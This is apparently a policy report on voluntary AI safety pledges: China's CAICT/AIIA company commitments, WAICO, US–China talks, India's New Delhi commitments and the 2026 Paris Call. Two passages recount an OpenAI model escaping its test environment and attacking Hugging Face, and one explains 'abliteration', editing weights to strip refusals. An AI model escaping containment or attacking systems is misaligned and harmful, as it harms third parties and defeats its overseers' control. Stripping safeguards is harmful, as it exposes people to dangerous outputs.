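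CAICT's announcement is the clearest example of a Chinese state body presenting the pledge as a national contribution. CAICT wrote that the additions reflected the "firm resolve and open attitude" of Chinese industry towards working with the rest of the world. It added that foreign colleagues at the conference, whom it did not name, had highly praised China for promoting voluntary commitments by leading companies. CAICT said it would "contribute Chinese wisdom and Chinese strength" to global AI safety governance by carrying out the framework and cooperating abroad. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing had used much the same wording in Paris about Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a government text, while CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, applied it to promises that companies would have to carry out.

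At the opening ceremony, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Ministers also had the conference's Global AI Governance Action Plan to promote. Its 13 proposals included shared platforms for safety testing, so that countries could recognise each other's results, and a global framework for sharing information about threats. Unlike the companies' pledge, which specified who should do what, the plan did not identify any government body that would implement it. For that reason, and because the plan came out under the conference's name, Concordia AI thought its practical effect was uncertain.

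### Was DeepSeek missing?

AI Frontiers reported that some key companies, "notably including DeepSeek", were absent from what it called the second round of commitments. The claim attracted attention because DeepSeek was China's best-known developer and had signed in December 2024. A refusal to sign again would have meant that the pledge was losing support while CAICT was promoting it abroad.

A reply posted to the article rejected this account. It described the so-called second round as AIIA's follow-up work plan, which companies had not signed because it set out future tasks. It added that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed that same July how they were carrying out the first pledge.

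The July text lists no companies, and CAICT does not seem to have collected a separate set of signatures for it. The 22 signatories CAICT counted in January 2026 were companies that had signed the December 2024 pledge. In its announcement, CAICT also spoke of working with "the signatory companies" to implement the new framework, which suggests that it considered a signature on the old text enough. There was probably never a list of signatories to the July text, so DeepSeek's absence from one is poor evidence that the company had withdrawn.

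The framework consists of seven commitments in the same style as the original six. It sets no tasks or dates and names no one responsible, so "work plan" is the wrong description. The plans for disclosure and testing are in CAICT's announcement, outside the framework. The reply therefore leaves open whether any company has accepted the new clauses. Six months later, CAICT was still reporting progress under the "six core commitments", the number in the December text. It would be hard to accuse DeepSeek of breaking the seventh commitment without evidence that the company had accepted it.

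Concordia AI found five new signatories on the pledge's website: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security vendors Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None was a leading developer of frontier models. Moonshot, which had not signed in December, was still missing. A year later its Kimi K3 model was prominent enough to fuel an American debate about Chinese open models, so its absence leaves a bigger gap in the pledge than DeepSeek's supposed absence.

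### What 18 companies disclosed

CAICT began collecting evidence from the signatories in March 2025 and published the results on a website that July. According to its blue book, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices under the six original commitments. The practices covered how companies organise their safety teams, manage risks, set baselines, conduct red-teaming and respond to emergencies.

The blue book does not name the 18 companies. If all of them were signatories, four of the 22 disclosed nothing and at least 13 of the original 17 took part, so it is quite likely that DeepSeek reported, as the reply to AI Frontiers said. The response rate is respectable for a voluntary pledge seven months old, and better than Chinese companies' record on the Seoul commitments.

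Concordia AI described the disclosures as "relatively generic" and found that they gave little insight into individual companies. The website offered short summaries of common practices. By comparison, readers can at least look up what Microsoft or NEC wrote under the OECD's scheme for the Hiroshima code and ask whether it is true.

Elsewhere in its blue book, CAICT reports that China Mobile issued guidelines on AI security risks, iFlytek audits its code for vulnerabilities, and Tencent built a tool that scans AI infrastructure. It cites Alibaba as an example of how a company sets red lines, with checks that cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. It cites OpenAI as an example of how a company decides which frontier risks are acceptable. CAICT would have had good reason to cite a Chinese signatory instead if one had disclosed a comparable policy on severe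 risks.

Nobody seems to have checked whether the disclosures were true. CAICT describes verification as a future step, saying that industry "can" use pledges, sandbox trials and cooperation between different parties to test companies' disclosures and help ensure they are accurate and effective. It also says that Chinese industry has no authoritative, unified system for measuring the safety of large models, and that different organisations' results are hard to compare.

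CAICT would also find it hard to inspect the signatories impartially, because it drafted the pledge, recruits and supports the signatories, collects their reports and promotes the results abroad. It thanks four signatories, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and Tencent, for helping with the blue book. It does have technical expertise, and runs a safety benchmark of over a million test items with more than 30 other organisations. But the benchmark measures how models answer, so it would not show whether a company has the safety team or emergency plan it reported.

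A Chinese model could also earn a good safety score in such a test partly because it is well censored. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that ten of the 17 original signatories had contributed to state standards that also restrict political content. A set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standards checks whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. CAICT's own benchmark covers content safety alongside data security and ethics. A foreign government would therefore need to see separate results for risks such as biological weapons before it could be reassured by the score.

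### The pledge in international coverage

The older version of the company pledges spread furthest. In February 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington held a seminar on the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of the evidence on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and more than 100 experts contributed, including some whom China had nominated or supported. Covering the event for China Daily, a state-run newspaper, Xu (2026) wrote in *Experts examine AI's potential risks* that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 had received attention for its guidance on classifying and countering risks, "alongside voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies".

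The state framework is guidance from TC260, a national standards committee, while in the pledge companies describe what they themselves will do. Xu put the two documents in one sentence under the heading "Framework highlighted", so a reader could take them for parts of a single national policy. It is also unclear whether the highlighting was done in the report or by speakers at the seminar. Even a mention in the report would not be an endorsement, because its contributors summarise evidence and make no policy recommendations.

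China Daily repeated in Washington that 17 companies had signed a pledge in 2024. Xu's number was out of date by then, since CAICT had counted 22 signatories the month before. The article does not mention the July framework or its new title.

In its own international comparison in the blue book, CAICT listed the Chinese pledge, which had 22 signatories, just before the Seoul commitments, which had 20. It summarised the Seoul text as a promise to complete specified tests before release, leaving out the thresholds and the promise to halt development. This summary makes the two pledges look equivalent, with slightly more support for the Chinese one.

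### State promises take over in 2026

Xi Jinping attended WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, according to Vaid (2026) in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. In his speech, he argued for openness and against the dominance of AI by "one country", according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping calls for ‘openness’, opposes ‘one country’ rule in AI* (2026). He also made offers that only a state could make. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

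These are political commitments. The training places are easy to count, but it is slightly unclear whose contribution they are. Graylin and colleagues attribute the offer to Xi, while Tsinghua CISS (2026), a research centre on security and strategy, mentions it together with the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which suggests that the new body would provide the places. If China pays for them, they are clearly a national contribution and don't require any company's agreement.

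The chair's statement likewise put governments at the centre, though, like the Chair's Summary at Bletchley, it does not commit the guests.

Company pledges seem to have dropped off the programme at the 2026 conference, though they had not been abolished. Graylin and colleagues, four China specialists, describe the conference at length, including its chips, open models and safety research. They mention CAICT as a standards body that took part in technical workshops and policy discussions, but they do not describe a new version of the pledge, new signatories or a second round of disclosures. CAICT may have announced something in one of the smaller forums, but if so, it attracted less attention than the 2025 release.

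Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, noted that safety was prominent from the high-level forums to Xi's speech. Xi asked for AI to remain safe and controllable, and one leading safety researcher joked that those passages "could have been written by me". Xi had thus taken over a subject that a research institute had handled the year before, which may help explain why CAICT's pledge received less attention.

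Specialists disagreed about what would follow from Xi's speech. Paul Triolo called its reference to safety groundbreaking and thought China's network of laboratories and institutes was maturing. Alvin Wang Graylin had heard that most leading Chinese developers treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome. He had also heard that regulators were mainly concerned with controlling information. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* was unsure whether the speech would lead to more technical research or only to tighter control of the industry.

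Both accounts help to explain why the pledge mattered less. Companies that follow rules because they have to will not put much effort into a promise that nobody enforces. The network that Triolo admires still lacks the power to make them cooperate. He found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent or Zhipu, or that its findings automatically affected whether regulators approved a model. A voluntary pledge to provide such access could have filled this gap, but neither the 2024 nor the 2025 text includes one.

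After the conference, there were signs that China's AI regulator and some companies were paying more attention to safety. Concordia AI reported in September that the regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI and risks at the intersection of AI and biology. Its newsletters that autumn also covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. Moonshot had never signed the AIIA pledge, so its decision to limit Kimi suggests that a company's own concerns, or pressure from its government or customers, can matter more than whether it signed.

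### What the World AI Cooperation Organization asks of its members

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The reported members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. When Li proposed the organization in 2025, it had only a "tentative" headquarters and no timetable. Within a year it had become an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.

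The agreement creates state obligations once in force, which made it a much stronger commitment than anything CAICT had released. However, Graylin describes WAICO as an infrastructure and capacity-building project for the developing world, with an agenda of training and access to computing power and data. The three goals China announced in 2025 were similar: cooperating on innovation, narrowing the AI divide and coordinating governance.

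Founding agreements of this kind usually require members to take part in the organisation's governing bodies, contribute to its costs and give its staff certain legal protections. Public accounts of WAICO mention no duty to test models, regulate developers or stop a dangerous release. Members would probably have to support the organisation but not take any specific steps to make AI safer. It could adopt standards later, perhaps in its first programme of work.

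Under WAICO, states promised to cooperate on development, not to test models, secure data and disclose risks as the companies had. Nobody at WAIC 2026 seems to have turned the companies' promises into obligations for states, although the Chinese government could make them binding in China on every company on the AIIA list.

Submissions to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, suggest why governments chose this subject. Graylin and colleagues report that, among more than 1,500 submissions, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building capacity. Many of the governments that China was courting had few frontier developers to regulate but badly needed training and computing power, so a company's promise to red-team its models would not have given them much.

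Some observers see WAICO as a rival to the UN, through which China could set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology. Others see it as a useful complement to the UN's proposed fund for skills, data and affordable computing. Graylin thinks the first group is right about China's intentions and the second is right about the programme's content. This seems fair, since WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai but its agenda resembles that of the proposed UN fund.

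### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The talks between the American and Chinese presidents also concerned state promises. The two touched only lightly on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. However, Concordia AI reported that month that the two countries had launched an AI dialogue. Triolo expected their September talks to be the first about "real frontier model guardrails and regulation".

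The Washington summit on 25 September had a more modest result. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

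The channel was less settled than the headlines implied. Writing for a small specialist outlet, Mills (2026) described in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* an agreement to discuss a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of incidents. He quoted the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". The accounts are compatible if the leaders agreed on the idea and left the design to officials. In this report's terms, that is a political commitment by two governments to talk and to warn each other.

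No company pledge appears in any of these accounts. Neither president seems to have cited his own companies' promises to the other as evidence of good behaviour, although both had such promises to cite. Trump turned to the companies four days later with the White House accord, which used the same "super intelligence" label. There is no sign that China was a party to the accord or had asked for it.

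The incident channel will nevertheless depend on companies, because a government can pass on a warning only if it has heard about the incident. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI governance and one of Graylin's co-authors, says the defenders used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after an American one refused to help. People at the private companies on both sides of the attack were the first to know the facts.

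In the fourth commitment of the Chinese pledge, companies promise to report security weaknesses in their infrastructure and to have a plan for responding to incidents, but the text does not specify who should receive the reports or how quickly. In the seventh, they promise to share experience and good practice internationally, which is useful but too slow for an emergency. For the channel to work, both governments will need to require or persuade developers to report promptly, and the existing Chinese pledge does not commit companies to do so.

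## How India announced company commitments at the New Delhi summit of 2026

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. On 19 February, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as a main result of the summit. In them, 13 AI developers promised to publish statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. The commitments suited India's interest in jobs and languages but left out the severe risks that companies had addressed in Seoul.

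### Usage statistics and language tests

The Indian government does not seem to have published the full text of the commitments. The closest substitute is a news agency report, ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), which seems to follow the document clause by clause.

Under the first commitment, companies will publish "statistical insights" based on "anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data" by the next AI summit. To prepare this data, a company removes whatever identifies its users, adds up what they do and sorts it into categories, such as types of task. It can publish the results itself or contribute them to an international effort. The aim is to help governments make policy on jobs and skills.

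Under the second, companies will test how well their systems work "on a subset of languages and cultural contexts". They will also work with local groups on tests for under-represented languages. They keep "flexibility" over which tools, benchmarks and AI systems to use.

The first commitment is easier to check because it has a deadline and should lead to a publication. But the reported wording does not specify how detailed the statistics must be or require figures for individual countries, so a company could publish only global percentages, which would contain little information about India. The second commitment has no deadline, and a company could mostly fulfill it by testing one model in Hindi and Swahili on a benchmark of its own choice.

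It is unclear who drafted the text. The reservations about privacy and flexibility protect the companies, so they probably had a hand in it.

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 signatories. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names 11 of them in *The Big Picture* (2026). Seven are foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). All the foreign companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, but none of the Indian ones had.

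### How the minister and the press presented them

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the commitments straight after a speech by President Emmanuel Macron. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he called them "a significant outcome" of the summit. He introduced two commitments but split the second into three as he read it out, so Digital Watch's summary lists four.

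Vaishnaw then called 12 executives to the stage by their first names, starting with "Sundar, Sam, Dario", and invited Prime Minister Narendra Modi to join them "in this major commitment". Modi had the executives raise their hands together. Axios (2026) reported that the moment went viral because Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would not hold hands.

The list of signatories only weakly supports the minister's claim that the initiative advanced a view of AI governance led by the Global South. Of the 11 known companies, seven are North American and four are Indian, so none come from Africa, Latin America or the rest of Asia. The promise on languages supports the claim better, since it would benefit speakers of under-represented languages in many poorer countries.

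Official descriptions of the commitments became more generous within weeks. NeGD's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government press release from March, says that companies promised "transparency in real-world AI applications" and would build inclusive AI products that work in many languages. The companies had agreed to publish usage statistics, which don't show how an application works, and to test systems in some languages, which is much less work than building multilingual products.

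Some reporters went further and, like The Statesman, attributed the promise to governments. Zee Business' *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026) called the commitments "India's new global plan". The mistake is understandable, because a minister announced the commitments in front of world leaders and named them after India's capital.

Smaller changes of wording had a similar effect. In ThePrint's account, the companies "recognise the value of partnerships with governments" that have useful datasets and expertise. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) describes the companies as collaborating with governments to develop datasets and benchmarks. In Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), "organisations and governments will collaborate" on this work.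 This last wording makes governments seem to share the duty, though no government is known to have accepted it.

### Why the subject changed

India had set out its priorities before the companies arrived. A background paper from PIB, the government's press office, described AI as a "strategic national tool" for spreading access to technology. The summit's working groups covered subjects such as skills, inclusion and energy use, and one focused on safe and trusted AI.

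The commitment on languages follows from this agenda, because an AI system that works well only in English is of little use to many Indians. The commitment also suited Sarvam, which used the summit to launch models covering 22 Indian languages. Anthropic announced that week that it was working on locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, so it had already begun some of the promised work when it signed.

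The commitment on usage data addressed a more awkward subject, AI's effect on jobs. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that speakers said little about the threat that AI coding tools might pose to India's huge technology workforce. Usage statistics could show the government which tasks people were handing over to AI, though they would not protect anyone's job.

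The New Delhi commitments do not include the risk thresholds or the promise to halt dangerous models that companies had accepted in Seoul, and Perrigo found no overt mention in them of earlier summits' work on AI risks. India did not ask companies to renew the Seoul commitments, as far as the published outcomes show, and there was no public review of which companies had kept them. Two months before the summit, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had still not published a full safety framework. The Seoul promises remained in place because nothing agreed in New Delhi replaced them.

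Fortune nevertheless called the new promises "safety commitments", and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes the second as extending safety testing to more languages. Testing in more languages could reveal safety problems, such as a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Tamil. But the reported wording is about capabilities and the quality of users' experience, so a company could keep the promise without testing any safeguards.

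People who work on AI risk were divided about how much to welcome the result. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Fortune it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. LatestLY reported that Cyrus Hodes, whose organisation AISC held safety events alongside the summit, welcomed the announcement but pressed for more. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control, which people had discussed urgently "in the corridors".

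### What the states signed

States endorsed a separate text, the New Delhi Declaration, released on 21 February. It had 88 endorsers at its release and later 92, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists as 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

The declaration does not mention the companies' commitments. The closest it comes is a sentence in which states "recognize the importance" of "industry-led voluntary measures", among other things. That phrase was already in a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). States had therefore settled almost all of their text nine days before Vaishnaw announced the commitments.

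Governments promised very little of their own in the summit declaration, and nothing as specific as the companies' promise to publish statistics by the next summit. They "take note of" or "recognize" a series of voluntary projects, including a charter on access to AI resources and a library of successful uses of AI. The firmest language is in the last paragraph, where they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) observes that the declaration has principles but no accountability mechanisms.

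The New Delhi declaration also left out the word "safety". Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. India's working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, but DGA Group reports that negotiators renamed it the "Trusted AI Commons". ISAS (2026) still described the declaration as a shared commitment to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", although the text uses only "secure" and "trustworthy" of those three adjectives.

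Britain and the United States both endorsed the declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that India succeeded in balancing different approaches. That is partly fair, since India also won over China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, but a declaration that requires so little is easy to endorse. The day before the declaration's release, Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings, an American think tank, suggests that the American endorsement may still show some openness to voluntary cooperation.

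### The investment total

Companies also pledged investments that week, and these were the summit's largest figures. Vaishnaw said that India expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years. The Asia Group put the commitments that officials had confirmed at over $250 billion, while EnterpriseAM reported $250 billion for infrastructure and another $20 billion for deep technology.

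These totals are hard to interpret. The conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035. Together they exceed Vaishnaw's figure, but much of the money would arrive long after the two years his figure covered. Microsoft's $50 billion was for the whole Global South, and according to The Asia Group, the company had committed to it before the summit.

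The government also presented the companies' investment promises as a national success. OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of a new Tata data centre business, Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru, and Google and Microsoft promoted large projects. Because India wanted these companies' money, it was poorly placed to press them on severe risks, even if it had wished to.

### What India promised itself

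As far as the reported wording shows, the Indian government took on no duties under the companies' commitments. It did not promise to supply datasets, collect the statistics or use them in its employment policy.

India made other promises that week. Singh and colleagues report that it aims to have 100,000 graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models, in its national computing programme by the end of 2026. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals. According to The Asia Group, India and the United States pledged in an accompanying partnership to regulate AI in ways that put growth ahead of restriction. These are political commitments, and the last makes India less likely to turn the companies' promises into law.

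India was willing to bind companies on a narrower subject. On 10 February, nine days before the announcement, it issued rules on deepfakes that can require platforms to remove content within three hours, DGA Group reports. The rules are binding, but only on companies operating in India. India could in principle also require language tests for models offered to Indian users, but it asked for a voluntary promise instead.

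### Delivery since February 2026

Companies still have time to keep the first commitment, because the next summit is in Geneva in 2027. A search of news coverage found no usage statistics or language tests that companies had published under the New Delhi commitments, but it did not cover the companies' own data releases, so some companies may already have published statistics that would count.

No public body seems to be in charge of following up. NeGD repeated the commitments in March but did not name one. The Asia Group expected companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the OECD's questionnaire on the G7's Hiroshima code. India belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so a pledge it had presented as led by the Global South would depend on a reporting system run by richer countries.

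The closest later development is a separate pledge from September 2026. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 initial signatories, including frontier AI companies and governments, that want to help people use AI in their own language. The foundation does not appear to have linked the pledge to New Delhi. One signatory, the Coalition on Digital Impact, used the announcement to call on developers to test their systems in languages with little available data (CODI, 2026). Thirteen developers had promised similar tests seven months earlier.

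## The Paris Call of November 2026, signed by governments and companies together

On 9 November 2026, heads of government and AI chief executives signed the same text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. At Seoul and New Delhi, companies and states had agreed to separate documents. Although both groups signed the Call, most of its specific promises fall on developers. The only concrete promise that governments make alone is to provide a safe way for whistleblowers to report risks.

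### From the G7 lunch at Evian to the Paris meeting

France chaired the G7 in 2026, and AI executives joined the leaders at its summit in Evian. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) dates that meeting to 17 June and describes the November talks as its continuation. The signatories also cite Evian in the Call, alongside the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and a UN Security Council meeting on AI held on 23 September.

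Of the nine companies that press reports named at the Evian lunch, eight were on the Call's first list of signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The ninth, Google DeepMind, did not sign. Microsoft and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were also on the list, bringing the number of companies to ten.

This overlap helps to explain why the list includes companies that do not build the most powerful general-purpose models. The guests at Evian included at least one company from every G7 country, among them Synthesia, best known for video avatars, and Black Forest Labs, best known for image generators. Several promises in the Call are addressed to "developers of frontier models", a term the text does not define, so companies like these could argue that the promises do not apply to them.

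According to the Élysée, the November meeting brought together the leaders of France and eight other countries, the US Treasury Secretary, representatives of the UN and the OECD, the heads of seven AI companies, and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* put the total at about 50 people, some in Paris and some online.

It is not publicly known who drafted the Call. The opening refers to "today's discussions" and the consensus they produced, but the Élysée posted the finished text that same evening, so officials had almost certainly written most of it beforehand. Companies probably saw drafts too, because some clauses are carefully worded to protect them. For example, the companies promise to support outside evaluation in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which helps a company that already has such arrangements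 and does not want to change them.

### Nine governments and nine companies

Two governments published different lists of signatories within a day of each other.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Cohere, Mistral AI, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
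| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The three extra governments, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, had all taken part in the meeting, and the nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly the nine whose leaders the Élysée had named as participants. The Prime Minister of Canada noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements and that the list was being updated. The three presumably needed a few more hours to approve the text. News reports lagged behind the updates, and Stanciuc still gave six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November.

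Sakana AI's absence from the second list is harder to explain. The Japanese company took part in the meeting and was on the first list, but the second list added Japan and omitted the company. Sakana may have withdrawn, or someone may have deleted it by mistake while adding Japan. Neither the company nor the French government seems to have explained the change. The Dutch list is the latest official one available, so the best figures are nine governments and nine companies, with some doubt about Sakana.

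The wording also changed slightly. In the versions published by the Élysée and the Dutch government, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification, probably because Ottawa posted an earlier draft. Verification would have been the most valuable item on the list, since it would let others check whether companies and governments had kept their word, but none of the promises that follow sets up a way to verify anything.

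Only five of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments are on the Dutch list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Only three of the nine companies (Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia) are based in a country whose government signed. The German and Italian governments did not sign, although Black Forest Labs and Domyn did, and the other four companies are American. Most of the companies therefore signed without the government that has the most power over them.

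### Who promised what

The Call contains promises by all signatories, by developers, and by "policy makers", meaning the governments that signed. The verbs range from "commit" to "recognize".

| Who promises | Verb | What they promise | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | "are committed to establishing" | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | A published framework, at any date |
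| Everyone | "agree to publish" | Non-sensitive results of evaluations, in a standard format, with a public repository | A repository with results in it |
| Everyone | "commit to ensure" | Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on each country's standards |
| Everyone | "recognize the value" | Better reporting of serious incidents | Nothing specific |
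| Developers | "commit to disclose" | Their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Published reports |
| Developers | "support", "where appropriate" | Evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Existing arrangements may be enough |
| Developers | "commit to implement" | Ways of shutting down models within their control | A working mechanism |
| Developers | "acknowledge" | The risk that people remove a model's safeguards | Nothing specific |
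| Developers | "recognize the importance" | Continuous risk management, monitoring and internal red-teaming | Nothing specific |
| Developers | "are committed to working on" | Clear internal governance with independent oversight | Some work on it |
| Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Nothing specific |
| Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | A channel that people can use |

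### The joint promises

The common framework is meant to cover dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the loss of human control over a model. These severe risks had dropped out of the New Delhi texts nine months earlier. The signatories intend to build the framework on existing ones and support it with common standards and tests, but they do not say who will write it.

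The promise to publish evaluation results would be the most useful to outsiders. Companies describe their safety tests in different ways, which makes it hard to compare models, and a standard format would help. But the signatories can withhold whatever they consider sensitive, and they write only that the repository "could encompass" material such as red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. The promise might be awkward for Britain, because ministers have refused to tell Parliament which companies give the AI Security Institute access to unreleased models.

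The promise to ensure compliance with safety standards, which sounds like the strictest in the Call, is only as demanding as the rules in each country. The standards have to be "established or recognized by competent national authorities", who would also oversee compliance, with help from independent evaluators. In a country without such standards, there would be nothing to comply with. In Finland, France and the Netherlands, the EU's AI Act already sets some rules, which companies have to follow whether or not they signed the Call.

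The signatories describe rapid alert systems as "essential" for preventing a chain of failures, and they want information on serious incidents to pass among companies, among governments and between the two. But they do not agree to create a mechanism for this, or even to explore one. They only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

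This is disappointing because two of the signatories had been involved in such an incident that summer, when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. The Call does not specify whom either company should warn, or how quickly, if something similar happens again.

### The developers' promises

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Five of the nine companies had already promised most of this in Seoul, and some had done so in Washington in 2023. The commitment is newer for Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia, which signed neither of the earlier pledges.

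The promise on independent evaluation has so many conditions that it is hard to see how a company could break it. Developers will support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", and in line with what they already do. A company could decide that no outside evaluation of a particular model was appropriate, and the Call gives nobody the authority to overrule it.

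The most distinctive promise is that developers will have shutdown mechanisms for their models, including during training and internal use. This matters because a model can cause harm before its release, as one did in the Hugging Face incident.

The new promise complements the one from Seoul without replacing it. In Seoul, companies promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below a threshold, but they said little about the technical means of stopping. In Paris, they promised the means without saying when they would use them, so a company that signed only the Call would not be required to use its off switch.

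The phrase "within their control" limits the promise further. A developer can switch off a model running on its own computers, but not a copy that somebody has downloaded. This affects several signatories, since Mistral and Black Forest Labs release open-weight models and Hugging Face hosts models from thousands of developers.

The companies deal with open models in a separate clause on "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They acknowledge that this is a risk and that they should address it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. They do not promise to make their models harder to alter or to remove altered copies from platforms.

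The last two clauses concern how companies run themselves. Developers recognise the importance of monitoring new capabilities in real time and of reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They also promise to work on a governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight. The companies that signed in Seoul had already promised to assign roles and resources. Independent oversight is new, but a promise to work on it is weak.

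### The governments' promises

The whistleblower promise is the clearest thing the Call asks of governments. They "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others with reasonable grounds can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. A reader could check this in each of the nine countries by looking for a channel and trying to find out who runs it.

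Protecting people from retaliation is harder than setting up a channel, because it usually takes a law that stops employers from dismissing or suing them. The governments do not say in the Call that they will pass one. Finland, France and the Netherlands already have to provide confidential channels for reporting breaches of certain EU laws, so the promise may require little of them. It could make more difference in Bahrain or Sierra Leone, but neither country is a centre of frontier AI development.

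A more serious problem is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based in the United States, which did not sign. An engineer in San Francisco could perhaps warn an office in Paris or London, but the French and British governments could do little if the company then fired her under American law. The promise would help most at offices in signatory countries, and at Mistral, Cohere and Synthesia.

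On liability, governments only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Their stated reasons are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. The second reason helps explain why nine companies were willing to sign a text that mentions liability.

Governments also share in the joint promises and could do a lot to carry them out, for example by publishing their safety institutes' results or recognising a common set of standards. But if the framework or the repository never appears, each signatory can say it was waiting for the others.

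### How Paris and London described the result

In the headline of its communiqué, the Élysée said that states, developers and researchers were committing to "concrete actions" on the safety of the most advanced models. Macron went further on X, claiming to have obtained commitments "from all" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and making developers take responsibility for their models.

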